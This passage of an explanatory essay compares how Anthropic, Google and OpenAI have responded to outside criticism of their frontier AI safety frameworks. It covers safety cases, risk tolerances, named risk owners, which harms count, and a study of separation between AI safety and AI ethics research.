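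People can also put pressure on a company by refusing to join it. Amodei writes that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false picture of what researchers care about. This kind of pressure also works only for practices that candidates can see. They could see whether a company has embedded evaluators, but they are unlikely to turn it down over a weakened commitment that it left out of its changelog.

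## Does it matter which field the critic comes from?

A critic's field affects which faults they notice, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a developer will act on the criticism. Developers have adopted one major method from older safety fields, the safety case. They have been slower to quantify risk or to name the person responsible for each danger, and they have mostly excluded lesser harms from their frameworks. The ideas they did adopt seem to have reached them more through AI safety researchers, technical standards and the law than through outside critics.

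### What insiders and outsiders ask

METR, GovAI and most of the AI safety community share the frameworks' basic assumptions that future AI could cause a catastrophe and that tests of dangerous capabilities can give warning of it. They tend to ask whether a particular threshold or test is right, as METR did about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. People trained in other fields more often ask whether a framework covers the right risks by the right method.

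There are plenty of exceptions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi, a member of the AI safety community, criticized this change in scope. He found OpenAI's reason unconvincing and quoted the old top threshold for persuasion, which was a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

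Outsiders also question thresholds. Kasirzadeh (2024) asks in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* what justifies defining a catastrophe by one number of deaths rather than another. Some critics belong to both groups. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for methods from aviation and nuclear power, and one author worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at the time.

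### Safety engineering and the safety case

In 2016, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five co-authors sorted AI accidents into technical problems, such as how a system can explore safely while it learns. Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of these problems with real failures.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. News reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The car was experimental, and its developers expected it to make mistakes, so a human operator was there to catch them, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the system but relied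 on it too much to react.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that a safeguard can work as designed and still fail because of how people use it. A developer that tests only its models and filters would miss such failures. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, nobody at OpenAI had turned on monitoring for one of the models involved.

Raji and Dobbe also discuss Watson, IBM's cancer adviser, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to use. Tests of whether a model could help build a weapon also rely on substitutes for the real thing. But Raji and Dobbe chose a few striking cases and were criticising a research agenda, so their paper can't show how common these faults are in company frameworks.

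In a related argument from 2023, Heidy Khlaaf, who trained as a safety engineer, said that engineers judge whether a system is safe for a defined use in a defined environment, and that a general-purpose model has neither. Her argument implies that a developer can measure a model's capabilities without learning whether any particular use of it is safe. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) critiqued the International AI Safety Report from a system safety perspective.

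A safety case partly answers Khlaaf's problem, because it is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and killed 167 people. The operator has to identify the major hazards, show how it controls them, and get the regulator to accept the argument.

Developers have adopted this method. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that can automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't use the term, but the company similarly documents a "justification" for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding.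 Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose.

These versions have no regulator, so each company judges its own argument. Even with outside scrutiny, a safety case can become a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

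Raji and Dobbe probably did not cause this change. Campos and colleagues cite several papers from 2024 and 2025 in which AI safety researchers had already applied safety cases to cyberattacks and misaligned models. When Google lists the work that informed its framework, it cites the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum.

### Putting numbers and names on risk

Campos and colleagues criticize developers for writing their frameworks without building on decades of work on risk management. They mainly want developers to state a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk they will not exceed. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures happen less than once per billion flight hours.

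The tolerance then determines how strong the safeguards have to be. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that its model helps criminals shut down a power grid. It estimates a 20% chance that a group tries this in a given year, and a 25% chance that an attempt succeeds without safeguards. The yearly risk without safeguards is 20% × 25%, or 5%, so the safeguards can fail at most one time in five. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 50%, they can fail at most one time in ten. If the developer can't build safeguards that good, Campos and colleagues want it to stop development until it can.

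Developers can reply that mature industries take such numbers from long records of failures, which frontier AI lacks. In the example, the safeguards needed depend on the 20% figure. If the true figure is 2%, the developer needs no safeguards, and if it is 80%, the safeguards can fail only one time in twenty. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts for estimates, but accept that current methods can't rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below a tolerance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsolved problems at each step of risk management.

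This is a strong reply, but aviation engineers get their number by combining the failure rates of a plane's parts, not by counting crashes, since nobody could fly one plane for 114,000 years to test it. The failure rates of AI safeguards are harder to combine because one jailbreak might defeat several filters at once. Still, even before a developer can measure risk accurately, it could state how much it would accept. Readers could then judge whether its evidence came close to showing that it had met that target.

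Google describes acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. It explains that the science is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants to balance safety with innovation, which a fixed limit would make harder. OpenAI goes further by estimating the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It counts a harm as severe if a single incident kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. But it gives no maximum probability, so outsiders can't tell how much risk it accepts.

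The lack of failure data can't explain why developers don't name a person responsible for each risk. Campos and colleagues recommend that a senior manager own each risk, that a separate chief risk officer challenge that manager, and that auditors report to the board. Google states that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities but doesn't specify who has them. OpenAI assigns responsibility to two of its legal entities, one for California's law and one for Europe's. Anthropic names its Responsible Scaling Officer, but he also approves releases, so he isn't separate in the way Campos and colleagues recommend.

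Neither Google nor OpenAI explains in its framework why it names nobody. If the absorption view is right, companies will accept advice that is easy to follow, and adding a name takes no effort. But it may be riskier than it looks, because journalists and courts would know whom to blame after an accident.

### What the thresholds measure

Kasirzadeh treats a safety framework as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from test scores and red-teaming, as a psychologist might infer intelligence from answers to puzzles. A measurement of this kind is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track, and reliable if different people using it get the same result.

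She applied this to the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly caused. She objects that several models could cause a disaster together even if each seems safe alone, since attackers might give each one a harmless-looking part of a task. She also objects that AI can contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, for example by provoking an arms race. She argues that red-teaming can't prove a model safe because testers can't try every input, and she wants developers to bear the burden of proof at higher levels of danger.

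Anthropic replaced that version two weeks after Kasirzadeh's article appeared. An outsider who works only from published documents always risks criticizing a version that will soon be replaced, however good the argument is.

OpenAI's 2026 definition of severe harm partly fits her criticism, because it covers risks to which a model "materially" contributes, even if it isn't the direct cause. The wording closely follows California's SB 53, so the law is a much more likely source than her article. The definition also requires the damage to come from a single incident, which excludes the gradual build-up of harm that worries her.

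Google makes allowance for the risk that competitors' models already pose, which is almost the opposite of what she suggests. Each release may add little risk on its own, but assessing them one at a time doesn't measure what attackers could do with several models together.

### Which harms count

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that AI safety's technical agenda was inadequate. They held that only a sociotechnical approach, which also examines the institutions and people around a model, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Stanford Ethics in Society, in its account of a workshop that Lazar co-organised, described community groups as a "notable omission" from much AI safety work, although they may have significant knowledge to offer.

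Part of the dispute is about what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, a hiring tool that discriminates against women is a safety problem, but many people in the field reserve the term for catastrophes. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, worries that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's systems and makes safeguards seem necessary only in extreme situations.

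Developers have mostly refused to widen their frameworks this far. Google leaves other harms to its general AI policies. In April 2026, it added a lower tier for "significant" harm that falls short of severe, but this covers only weapons of mass destruction and models that might undermine human control. The new tier lets Google act earlier on dangers it already tracked, so it doesn't address Lazar and Nelson's criticism.

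Manipulation is the main exception, and companies disagree about it. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. OpenAI then included manipulation in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, but without risk tiers, because it considers the field too new and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. Google DeepMind (2026) shows that tests are at least possible. Its researchers randomly assigned people to an AI model, with or without explicit steering, or to a comparison group without AI, then measured changes in their beliefs and behavior. Google still calls its threshold exploratory. OpenAI probably returned to the subject more because of law than because of critics, since the framework's four risk categories match those in the EU's Code of Practice.

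The best defence of a narrow scope is that it makes a framework easier to enforce. A company can stop a release if tests show the model helps novices make a biological weapon. But almost every model shows some bias, so a rule to stop whenever testers find bias would block almost every release, and staff would soon look for ways around it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a similar complaint from engineers, who find that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a model.

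A narrow scope doesn't guarantee clear rules, though, as Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds show. A company can also set rules about lesser harms outside its framework, as OpenAI did with the launch rule it adopted after the GPT-4o update. That may be the better arrangement, provided those rules are also public and someone checks them. Otherwise, an employee who finds a serious but not catastrophic harm will have no published commitment to cite.

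The table shows how far the two most recent frameworks from Google and OpenAI go.

| What critics wanted | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Developers' stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Adopted above critical capability levels | Adopted under another name | None given for judging their own cases |
| A numerical limit on risk | Refused | Adopted in name, with estimates but no published limit | Google considers the science immature. OpenAI gives none. |
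| A named owner for each risk | Adopted in name | Adopted in name, by legal entity | None |
| Coverage of combined and indirect harms | Mostly refused | Adopted for indirect harms from a single incident | None |
| Coverage of harms below catastrophe | Refused, except for a lower tier within existing risks | Refused, except that its legal definition starts at 50 deaths | Google covers them in other policies. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm. |

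OpenAI's new framework also cites two general standards for managing AI risk, ISO 42001 and one from the US standards agency NIST. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found that frameworks generally ignored the risk management literature. The citations are a change in line with that finding, and they suggest that a critic from another field might achieve more by helping to write a standard than by writing to a company.

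### How separate are the fields?

Roytburg and Miller tested whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from about 102,000 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed an author as "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if all the matching keywords came from one list, and as "mixed" otherwise. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

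In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. Random pairing would give roughly half, so the separation is real. But the percentage appears to leave out mixed authors, because the rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% only if there are no other groups. Mixed authors make up 51% of the people in the network, so the literature is less divided than the 83.1% figure implies, though some authors may count as mixed because of a single keyword.

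Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because 88.1% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, so this finding is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Their evidence on distance is better, since only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

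None of this measures the quality of safety frameworks. Companies publish frameworks outside conferences, and the study excludes industry reports and preprints, where much of the argument about frameworks takes place. It also counts co-authorship, though people can learn a lot from the work of researchers they have never written with. Safety engineering and risk management weren't among the fields it compared, so it can't show how isolated AI safety is from the people who developed safety cases and risk tolerances.

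The hidden-profile experiments give some reason to think that isolation does harm, since groups do better when members with different information disagree. To test whether this applies to frameworks, researchers would need to know who drafted each one and whom the drafters consulted. They could then check whether teams with more varied training caught more of the faults that reviewers later found. Developers could help by publishing the names of the outside experts they consult and what each advised.
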